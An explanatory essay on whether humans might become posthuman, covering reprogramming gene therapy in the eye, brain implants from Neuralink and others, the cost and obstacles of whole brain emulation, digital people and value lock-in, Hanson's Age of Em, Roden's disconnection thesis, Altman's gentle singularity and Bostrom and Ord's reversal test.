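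Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, is testing this in people with damaged optic nerves. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported the first treatment in June. Doctors inject a harmless virus carrying three of the four genes into the eye, and the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to switch them on. The company left out the fourth gene because of its link to cancer. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that about 18 participants are planned and that any harm would be fairly contained in the eye. If the genes stay switched on too long, cells could lose their function or turn cancerous.

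In October, Life Biosciences (2026) published results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect after 56 days, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two did better on a visual field test, with clear improvement at 28% or more of the points tested. These results are encouraging about safety but provide very little evidence about whether the treatment works, because the trial has no untreated group and people often improve on this kind of test through practice.

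Treating the whole body would be far harder than treating one type of cell in one eye. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that anyone can strike the right balance across all the cells of an adult without serious side effects. That doubt seems reasonable for the next decade or two. Nobody has yet shown that reprogramming extends human life.

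### By 2050 or 2100

Lives far beyond the present record are almost out of the question by 2050, because anyone who turns 130 that year is 106 today. Life expectancy could still jump sooner, because statisticians calculate it from the death rates of a single year. If the risk of death fell to 0.2% a year at every age in 2049, life expectancy that year would be 500 years, although no one would have lived that long. This would take a cheap treatment that rejuvenated nearly everyone, old people included, within 23 years. It is hard to see how that could happen without AI of the kind Amodei describes, and even with such AI it would be very fast.

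A posthuman healthspan by 2100 looks much more achievable. A woman who is 36 today will be 60 in 2050 and 110 in 2100. If a treatment that halves the speed of ageing arrives in 2050, she will have the body of an 85-year-old at 110. If the treatment slows ageing by three quarters, she will have the body of someone in their early seventies. The second case would clearly count as a posthuman capacity, and it requires neither escape velocity nor a thousand-year life. It does require a treatment that arrives by mid-century and works far better in humans than anything so far. A life expectancy of 500 years by 2100 would be much harder to achieve, because ageing would have to be almost completely stopped or reversed.

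Embryo selection won't reach the cognitive threshold by 2100 unless lab-grown eggs and sperm allow many rounds of selection without waiting for children to grow up. Gene editing could produce a few people with unprecedented abilities by then, if researchers identify hundreds of causal variants, edit them safely, and find a country that allows it. The first of them might be born around 2060 and reach adulthood around 2080. They would still be a small share of the population, because most people alive in 2100 will probably have been conceived naturally.

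## How close are brain implants and copied minds?

Implants and mind copying both start from an existing mind, so neither requires waiting for a child to grow up. About a hundred people have received experimental implants that let them control a computer with their brain activity. Nobody has yet made a faithful working copy of any brain, even that of a worm with 300 neurons.

### What an implant picks up

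Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. A brain-computer interface records spikes with many electrodes and translates them into commands for a machine. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

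The electrodes detect electrical spikes from neurons, not words or thoughts as such. While a patient attempts a series of known movements, software learns which pattern of spikes goes with each one, so that it can later infer the intended movement from the spikes. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two paralysed people who tried to move their fingers while an AI model predicted which key each movement was aimed at. One of them typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. Speech implants work in much the same way, using attempted movements of the mouth and throat. The software predicts which sounds the patient is trying to make, then finds the words that fit best.

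The longest test of a speech implant in daily life involves Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), a surgeon implanted 256 electrodes in his brain in 2023. Over nearly two years, he used them at home for more than 3,800 hours without needing researchers present, and produced close to two million words at an average of 56 a minute. In controlled tests, the system got more than 99% of words right. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99% accuracy roughly one in ten would contain a mistake. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

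Accuracy has improved much more than speed. In 2023 a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute with a similar implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. That year's systems got around one word in four wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man* (2024).

### How many people, and at what risk?

The figure of a hundred people comes from Will Biederman, quoted in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Biederman designed the chip in Neuralink's first implants and now runs Bridge Neurotech, which is developing a wearable device that needs no surgery. He therefore has a reason to stress how few people have chosen an operation. His count leaves out simpler devices such as cochlear implants, which are far more common.

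Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman (2026) stresses that the implant is still experimental.

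Some of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled back out of place. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10% to 15% of his electrodes worked, compared with 39% in the second patient. *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's announcements by the French fan site Tesla Mag, says that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company changed its methods. The company also claims that the device has caused no serious side effects. Outsiders can't yet check much of this, and Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data from the company's speech trial are still to come.

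Other companies have made different compromises. Synchron places its device in a blood vessel, which avoids open brain surgery but leaves the electrodes further from the neurons. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes into the brain. It claims in its *Clinical Study* that its implant can transmit more than 200 bits of information a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This is a benchmark for the device and is little guide to how fast a patient could communicate with it.

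### Restoring an ability or exceeding one

By Neuralink's figures, several of its participants have caught up with healthy people in one task, moving a cursor. A healthy person using a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second. Ten bits a second is equivalent to picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second, and one participant passed that rate in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says the company now wants to reach 140 words a minute through speech, which would still be slightly slower than conversation.

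These numbers will probably improve. Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, engineers adjusted only 1% of a model trained on one participant, and it worked better for a second participant than that person's existing model. So people's brains seem to have enough in common for earlier users' recordings to help new users.

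But a cursor that moved twice as fast as a mouse wouldn't make anyone posthuman in Bostrom's sense, because these implants only pass on commands the brain has already formed. To improve memory or reasoning, a device would have to change the brain activity that precedes those commands, probably by stimulating very large numbers of neurons in the right pattern. None of these trials attempts that.

Healthy people also have much less to gain. Without an implant, hardly anyone could understand Harrell's speech, whereas a healthy person can already talk, type and use a mouse. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) quotes Biederman as saying that the risks of neurosurgery can't be dismissed and that nobody really wants a hole in the head.

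### Merging with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that humans had already begun to merge with machines. He was thinking of phones, search engines and social media, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). In 2016 he described a "full-on-crazy version" of the merger in which people upload their brains to the cloud, as the philosopher Émile Torres recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Torres opposes the merger but agrees that it has begun, citing students who let chatbots think for them.

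The claim that people are merging with technology is true but trivial if relying on a phone counts as merging. Torres admits that people have been merging with technology in this sense since the first stone tools. The more interesting claim is that a link between brain and computer could become so fast that a person and an AI system would work as a single mind.

The closest thing to this so far is a feature Neuralink is testing. The user thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on a computer. That could greatly help someone who can't speak or move, but anyone else can do the same by talking to a phone.

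A faster link between brain and computer would help a healthy person less than it might seem. Most people read well over 200 words a minute, so they can already take in text from an AI system several times faster than Harrell's implant lets him speak. AI systems can write far faster than anyone can read, so the limit is how quickly a person can understand the text, and a faster link would not change that. An implant would have to do part of the understanding itself, and nobody has shown how to make one that does.

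Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is the company most openly committed to the idea. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Merge wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without putting anything into brain tissue. It says it thinks in "decades rather than years".

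Merge has shown very little so far. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an unsigned industry database, lists no published data from humans, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't said what it will use the interface for. Some evidence comes from Forest Neurotech, the non-profit where two of Merge's founders previously worked. Its researchers used ultrasound to detect hearing-related signals in people with brain injuries.

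Ultrasound reveals brain activity indirectly. The waves bounce off moving red blood cells, and more blood flows to highly active neurons. The change in blood flow lags behind the neurons' firing, which makes a fast interface difficult. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) gives this as one reason to expect that solid results will take more than a decade. It adds that Merge may have to put hardware under the skull because bone distorts the waves.

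Ultrasound images of the brain are also coarse. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a company blog, presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph says the physics allows a million separate pixels across the brain, which has 86 billion neurons, so each pixel would cover about 86,000 of them. A thousand electrodes record in far more detail but capture at most 0.001% of the brain, by Aleph's estimate. No existing method combines that detail with coverage of the whole brain, and a true merger would probably need one that does.

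### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would do this.

To copy a mind, researchers would first record neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. After death, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. At 30 nanometres a slice, a cubic millimetre of brain yields about 33,000 slices. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

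Modellers then write equations to describe how the neurons behave. A simple model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, while a detailed one follows the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. Modellers adjust the numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, they run the model and connect it to a real or virtual body, so that it receives sensory signals and its output produces movement.

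Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which also gives them for the same internal reasons. In their example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

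### From a fly to a human

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. In 2025 they published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the largest piece of mouse brain yet reconstructed in such detail.

| Brain | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ with 120,000 neurons, 0.2% of the brain |
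| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ with 16,000 neurons, 0.00007% of the brain |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The human sample is also much less finished than it looks in the table, because people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the actual cost would probably be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. To bring the total below $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. It has halved about every five and a half years since the worm map of 1986, and at that pace it would reach one cent in the mid-2090s. AI could shorten the wait considerably. The latest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors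 of the most important kinds, which has cut the cost of checking to about the cost of taking the images.

Storage is a smaller problem. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which could cut the number of drives to about 20 million.

### Why a wiring map isn't enough

Biologists published the connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, but that hasn't been enough for anyone to emulate the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl but can't yet learn or follow a scent as a real worm does.

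An electron microscope shows that two neurons connect, but it reveals little about the molecules at the connection. Those molecules help determine whether a signal makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and by how much. If a map showed 20 connections but not which ones excite and which inhibit, it would fit more than a million different circuits.

Some signals don't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm has genes for over 300 small proteins of this kind. When researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted. A connectome also records the brain's connections at only one moment, and a living brain keeps changing them as it learns.

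Wiring is still very informative. Models of the whole fly brain based on its connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But a model can get one circuit right without reproducing the whole animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no model that scored well on all ten features they rated.

A video of a virtual fly walking is weak evidence that the animal's brain has been emulated, because programmers can tune the body or fill gaps in the brain model until the movement looks right. The team behind a virtual worm in 2005, for example, used machine learning to supply values nobody had measured. Zanichelli and colleagues want to see whether a model predicts neural activity it was not fitted to, and whether it responds as the animal does when particular neurons are switched on or off. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90%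 of the animal's neurons. The field has no agreed set of tests, so companies and laboratories can largely choose their own.

### Scans, computers and neuroscience

Bostrom says that the poorer the brain scan and the less computing power available, the more neuroscience an emulation needs.

If a scan recorded every molecule in a brain and a computer was powerful enough to simulate them all, programmers could use the laws of physics to simulate the brain without knowing how memory works. If the scan showed only the wiring, they would need enough neuroscience to work out the strength of each connection from its shape. With a weaker computer, they would also need to know which details they could safely leave out.

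Computing power may not be the main obstacle if fairly simple simulated neurons are good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating all 86 billion would take up to about 340 quadrillion calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. A leading AI chip has 288 gigabytes, so that much memory would require roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, fewer than the largest AI data centres already have. Getting the chips to exchange signals fast enough would be harder. If the model had to include individual molecules, it would need vastly more computing power.

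Nobody knows how much detail copying a mind requires, so the missing neuroscience is the larger problem. Recording more of the living brain would help, but no one has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see every spike. In mice the record is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain. Scientists can study dead tissue under a microscope for years, but a living brain tolerates only a limited number of probes and amount of light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure determines behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure nearly everything, and then applying the rules to scans of larger brains. This seems the most sensible plan available, though it could fail if mammalian neurons follow rules that fly neurons don't.

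### When might someone emulate a human?

Expert guesses range from a few decades to never. In a 2025 paper, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimates were about 2045 for an emulated worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Hayles doubts that anyone will ever download a human personality. Altman is more hopeful. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies. A preserved brain could be uploaded at any later time, so signing up doesn't commit him to a prediction of when uploading will be possible.

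The small size of the field is one reason to expect a long wait. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money could speed up the research a great deal, especially the scanning, since many microscopes can image different pieces of the same brain at once.

Advanced AI will probably arrive before copied minds. Its developers can test a new idea in days, and they don't have to reproduce a particular person's brain, as an emulation must. Karnofsky gives even odds of transformative AI by 2060, which is 65 years before the neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation. Work on emulation might itself lead to advanced AI first, because engineers could borrow a principle from the brain long before they understood the rest of it.

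AI could bring the date forward. If about a century of ordinary neuroscience remains, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, human emulations might arrive about ten years after such AI. AI is well suited to speeding up the work of tracing neurons and fitting models, but experiments on living brains would be harder to speed up because animals would still take just as long to learn and form memories. If those experiments are the slowest task, the wait would be longer than a decade, but such AI would still make a human emulation before 2100 much more likely.

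## How strange could a posthuman world be?

If someone does manage to copy a human mind, the copy could have the same memories, jokes and bad habits as the original. It would be strange because people could do things to it, as software, that they can't do to a person.

### Life as software

In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky argues that digital people could copy themselves, run faster or slower, return to a saved earlier state, and live in surroundings that a programmer controls completely. These abilities could make life far better or far worse.

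A digital person with a hard problem could make several hundred copies of herself, let each try a different approach, and then make many more copies of whichever one succeeded. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money.

Copying people would also make it easier to learn what is good for them. A trial usually needs about 400 people in each group to detect a small benefit from meditation, say a fifth of a standard deviation, because people differ so much. Two copies of one person would start out identical. If copies who lived the same way typically drifted apart by no more than the size of the benefit, about ten pairs would be enough. Karnofsky thinks such experiments could let the social sciences progress as physics has.

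The danger is that copies may have no say in what is done to them. If the owner of a server is allowed to run anything on it, he can copy someone, force the copies to work, and experiment on them. If he also publishes the person's file, nobody can ever be sure they have freed every copy.

Karnofsky suggests that digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than we do. The table shows how such speeds would affect them, assuming that messages between cities travel through ordinary optical fibre.

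| Speed compared with ours | A day in the outside world feels like | An hour's talk with an ordinary human feels like | London waits for a reply from New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 hour | 0.06 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 6 weeks | 1 minute |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 114 years | 16 hours |

Fast minds could do a great deal of science in a day, but they would have to run on computers close together to talk without long delays. They would also have a large political advantage. A government running at a thousand times human speed could spend months planning its response to a protest that had begun an hour or two earlier.

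Resetting could also help or harm people. Karnofsky imagines New Yorkers who send copies of themselves to live in Chicago. A copy who regretted the move could replace itself with a fresh copy of the version that had stayed. Some people would see this as a cure for regret and others as a kind of death. If a prisoner started to resist, a jailer could use the same technique to restore him to the way he was last week.

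Digital people who controlled their own surroundings could avoid hunger, disease and severe pain. They could make assault impossible by programming their surroundings never to transmit the sensation of a punch. But if someone else controlled the surroundings, that person would have almost unlimited power over them. Karnofsky therefore thinks a world of digital people would need to protect their basic rights effectively.

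### Values that never change

Karnofsky describes how a digital ruler could achieve "lock-in", meaning that a regime or an ideology becomes close to permanent. Human tyrannies end partly because tyrants die, but a digital ruler wouldn't have to, and nothing around him would wear out as long as the server kept running. He could reprogram the virtual environment so that certain things, such as who is in power, can never change. If the citizens came close to changing one of them, the program would block the action or reset everything to an earlier state. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long expansion into space it might be light years from anyone who wanted to.

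A good society could use the same method to rule out dictatorship or guarantee basic rights for a very long time. Karnofsky hopes that people would first take time to become wiser and fairer. If they made their values permanent too early, their mistakes would become permanent too.

He says he knows of few in-depth analyses of lock-in, and his sketch leaves some gaps. A server needs energy and spare parts, so someone has to deal with the physical world, which the ruler can't reprogram. The ruler might also change his mind over ten thousand years, unless he arranged for the program to reset him too. Locking one server also leaves all the others free, so to fix the values of a whole civilization, someone would probably have to take control before it spread out.

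Lock-in would still be a more serious prospect for digital people than for us. A ruler who doesn't age and can undo any rebellion might be able to keep lowering the risk of being overthrown for centuries.

### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in great detail a single scenario in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson uses mostly standard economics and social science to predict how they would live. He assumes that human intelligence is so complicated that engineers will be able to copy it before they understand it. Ems therefore arrive before any other kind of AI that could do their jobs, and nobody can redesign them much.

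Wages in this world fall close to subsistence. Suppose an em engineer earns $50 an hour, while the computer, electricity and cooling that keep her running cost $1. Each extra copy yields $49 an hour in profit, so firms keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. Talent doesn't protect an engineer's wage, because the best engineer costs no more to copy than the worst. Refusing to be copied doesn't help much either, since one equally good engineer who agrees can fill every post. Farming populations went through a similar but much slower process, in which higher wages led to more surviving children and then to lower wages.

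In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the research group Epoch AI makes a related argument about AI in general. If the number of workers grows much faster than the stock of railways and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less output and wages fall. A wage of $1 an hour would run an em but wouldn't feed and house a biological human.

Biological humans would have to live on what they own. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year, though someone with no savings would gain nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agree humans could remain comfortably above subsistence while far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to keep going. That depends on the machines respecting human property. Hanson's ems run up to a thousand times faster than humans, so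 each human year could contain a thousand years of em politics, and few property claims from a thousand years ago are still in force.

Ems live in huge virtual cities, form clans of copies of the same person, and rank one another by speed. Hanson expects them to return to the religious attitudes of farming societies. Their poverty would be unusual, because virtual food and furniture would cost almost nothing. A poor em could have a palace but couldn't afford much time in it when nobody was paying for her to run. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), Hanson tries to reassure readers by noting that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan thinks this sort of reassurance only makes the future sound worse.

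Caplan's more important criticism, also on Econlib, concerns Hanson's method. Hanson argues that ems will do what humans typically do because they are copies of humans, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen minority. Caplan expects employers to choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", which would make most of the book's detail wrong. He is right that evidence about average people is a poor guide to a group selected this strictly, but he may be wrong about whom employers would choose, since they also need people who can sell, negotiate and lead.

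Caplan adds in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that only about 2% of Hanson's book is about biological humans. He thinks the share would be about half if Hanson were really neutral on whether ems are as human as we are.

The weakest assumption is that ems come first. Reviewing the book, Bayesian Investor (2016) judged its most uncertain assumptions to be those about how hard human intelligence is to understand, and since then other kinds of AI have advanced much faster than brain emulation. The predictions about clans and religion depend on ems arriving first, but the argument about wages doesn't, because any cheap and capable artificial worker would have the same effect. Hanson can describe his future in such detail because the minds in it are ones we already know. Bayesian Investor also considers the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when more unusual minds might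 dominate.

### Minds nobody can describe in advance

The philosopher David Roden is interested in minds we don't know. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) starts from what he calls the "Wide Human", the vast network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines that keep one another going. The network also includes toothbrushes and mobile phones. Its descendants could be computer programs or children with edited genes. According to the disconnection thesis, a descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the network and to function and reproduce outside it. Any descendants of that being are posthuman too.

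Bostrom would count a healthy 200-year-old woman who works in an office as posthuman. Roden wouldn't, because she still belongs to the network of humans and their technology. He also wouldn't count a brilliant AI system that people have to build, repair and supply with power. A much less intelligent machine might qualify if it mined its own metal and built copies of itself.

The definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks nobody can find out before they exist. Many technologies might produce them, and the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype. Even then, he expects posthumans to emerge from a process that people can understand only by letting it run. He compares us to a nineteenth-century forecaster reading the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Programming languages later grew out of such work, but nobody at the time could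 have foreseen the computer's effect on the world.

Roden gives examples of how different posthumans might be. They might share thoughts in a richer format than language and lose the ability to hold a belief that fits into a sentence, such as the belief that snow is white. They might have experiences but no sense of being a self, and so no idea of a life that could go well or badly for them.

In his later book, *Posthuman Life*, Roden argues that no philosophical principle limits how strange posthumans could be. Part of his case rests on what he calls "dark phenomenology", experiences that affect us without improving our ability to describe those experiences. For example, someone may be able to tell two very similar reds apart when they are side by side, but be unable to say an hour later which one she is looking at. If we don't fully understand even our own experience, we can't use it to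 work out what every possible mind must be like. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this with Thomas Nagel's argument that humans can't know what it is like to be a bat.

Roden says that posthumans might be very hard to understand, but that there are no grounds for calling them incomprehensible in principle. If nothing could be known about them, Hanson's book would be a waste of effort. Humans and posthumans might separate gradually, and some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways. *Mind Everywhere* suggests that AI could one day translate between radically different kinds of mind.

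The comparison with bats also shows how much an outsider can learn. Biologists know how far a bat's sonar reaches and what the bat hunts with it, even though nobody knows what the sonar feels like. Similarly, we can be confident that posthumans would need energy and couldn't send signals faster than light, and that if they were software they could be copied. We can infer something from this about how many of them there could be and how fast they could spread, but little about what they would want.

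Roden overstates his case when he writes that speculating about future technologies "affords no substantive information about posthuman lives". An emulation of a particular person would begin with that person's character and memories, so we would already know a lot about it. Roden is more convincing about later generations. After a thousand rounds of redesign, knowing the original person might help us understand the result no better than knowing about an early mammal helps us understand humans.

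### Why it might feel ordinary

Sam Altman expects a much less alarming future. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) wrote that the "takeoff" had begun and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He said progress always looks steep in advance and flat in hindsight, and that people amazed by AI writing a beautiful paragraph were soon asking when it would write a beautiful novel. He expects the 2030s to be "wildly different" in important ways, but he also expects people to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

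Exponential growth does work this way. Something that doubles every year is always twice as large as it was a year ago and half as large as it will be in a year, so the curve ahead always looks equally steep. But if AI speeds up research, the doubling time itself may shrink, and the curve ahead would then look steeper as time went on. People would have to adapt faster and faster, and Altman doesn't show that they could.

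His evidence is also limited. He points to the years from 2020 to 2025, when AI improved enormously and life went on, but he admits that robots weren't walking the streets and people still died of disease. People might react less calmly to meeting copies of themselves than they did to chatbots.

Altman also has a company to promote. Faster, Please!, a newsletter generally in favour of rapid progress, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is reassuring people when things will go badly by default. Ars Technica (2026) describes his message as "AI is all upside", which is a little unfair, because Altman does say that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and the first item on his list of things to do is working out how to get AI to act on what people really want.

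The philosopher Andy Clark (2000) offers a deeper reason to expect continuity. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, he argues that human thinking has depended on tools ever since people began to speak. To multiply 667 by 999, most people multiply 9 by 7, write down the result and move on to the next pair of digits. The brain does small steps that suit it, and the paper stores the results. In Clark's view, the brain and the paper solve the problem together. He thinks it may be a mistake to picture human nature as fixed, with tools merely added to it, because tools and culture shape the brain as it grows.

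On this view, a brain implant is the latest of many additions to the mind. Earlier ones also caused alarm. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* cites the warning Plato attributed to Socrates that writing would weaken people's memory. Socrates may have been right, but hardly anyone who can read would give up writing.

One reply is that AI takes over a different part of the work. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that earlier tools such as calculators carried out set procedures or retrieved information, whereas language models can do the reasoning that combines the results. A student who asks a chatbot for a finished essay controls very little of the work, unlike the person in Clark's example, who uses a pen but still directs the calculation. Clark himself expected the line between user and tool to become "flimsy" once tools began adapting to their users.

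Clark's view also fits surprisingly well with Roden's. Roden cites Clark in support of the idea of the Wide Human, then asks what would happen if part of that network stopped needing people. The fact that humans have always relied on tools doesn't rule this out.

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi claims that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, people's lives changed beyond recognition, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. There were even vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong takes it up, saying that even in the oldest professions, our ancestors would hardly recognize the working day.

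Shalizi shows that a change can fit the usual loose descriptions of a singularity without producing posthumans. The world didn't reach any of Bostrom's specific thresholds in the industrial age. But an earlier upheaval is no evidence against a later one. According to Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2010), Hanson also counts industry as a singularity, the latest of four. Altman can take little comfort from Shalizi's history either, since Shalizi calls the transformation "profoundly dis-orienting" and dates its close to the end of the First World War.

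Cowen makes a milder comparison in the column that TechCentral reprinted. He says that visitors from 1921 would find the basic structures of our world familiar and wouldn't think of us "as somehow not human". His point is that the last century's changes were mild compared with those he expects in the next. The visitors would recognize us largely because we are still born, grow old and die much as they did, but they might not recognize a healthy man of 180 or an office staffed by 500 copies of one accountant.

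### Strange to whom?

Karnofsky and Altman could both be right, because a future that seems very strange to people who hear about it beforehand may seem ordinary to the people who live in it.

In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every month, making it about 4,000 times larger within a year. That would bewilder a biological human. But for an em (an emulated human mind) running a thousand times faster, a month lasts 83 years, so the economy grows by less than 1% per subjective year, which is slower than the growth most Americans alive today are used to.

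How people experience a change depends largely on how much of it happens within their lifetime. If the industrial transformation ran from about 1750 to 1918, it took several generations, and nobody lived through all of it. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a transformation of that size would take about 17 years. A child could start school in the world of 1750 and finish university in the world of 1918. Migrants have made almost as large a leap by moving from remote villages to modern cities, but they joined people who already knew how to live there, whereas in a fast transition everyone would be new to the world they were living in.

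The distinction therefore removes much of the disagreement about whether the future will be weird, but it doesn't settle whether the future will be posthuman. Bostrom's thresholds for lifespan, population and ability don't depend on how anyone feels, so people with a life expectancy of 500 years would live in a posthuman world even if they found it dull.

A feeling of normality would not show that life was going well, because someone who controlled a digital world could adjust it, or reset its inhabitants, until they felt that everything was normal.

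Altman, Hanson and Roden also differ in who they imagine getting used to the new world. For Altman, it is today's people and their children, who adapt as the changes come. In Hanson's scenario, the ems who find their world ordinary are copies of a small number of humans, and everyone else has retired. Roden's posthumans might have no selves, in which case nothing could seem ordinary to them.

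## Would humans be changed or replaced, and should either be welcomed?

The human condition could end because people changed or because something else replaced them. Transhumanists hope people will change. A smaller group, the successionists, think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Bioconservatives oppose both outcomes, and some critics think the debate mainly serves the technology industry.

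### The case for change

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good for the people living them, though he accepts that others could be terrible. He starts from things people already want, such as good health, a better memory or a deeper enjoyment of music. He thinks it would be odd if these stopped being good just beyond the most any human has had.

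One objection to enhancement is that the person who benefited would no longer be you. But people already survive enormous changes as they grow up. A four-year-old can't imagine what she will care about at forty, yet hardly anyone thinks of growing up as a kind of death. This reply works best for gradual changes that leave memories and plans in place, so it is much more convincing for a drug that slows ageing than for a redesign of someone's personality.

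In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether people oppose a change merely because it is a change. Their main example was intelligence. Suppose a critic believes that a safe treatment that raised everyone's IQ by ten points would make the world worse. Bostrom and Ord would then ask whether the world would be better if everyone lost ten points. Hardly anyone thinks so. A critic who doesn't must believe that today's level is the best one, or very close to it, although nobody chose it. That could be true, but the critic needs to explain why. If the critic can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect a bias towards the status quo.

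A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so a critic might say that evolution has already produced the best level of intelligence. But these drawbacks matter less now that food is plentiful in most places and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads. Evolution also favours the traits that leave the most descendants, which needn't make for a good life.

Or the critic might point to the difficulty of adjusting to the change. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second story, in which a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence and doctors prevent the loss with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so people become cleverer than they were at the start. If nobody would then want to reverse the treatment, it is hard to see why using it without the poison would have been wrong.

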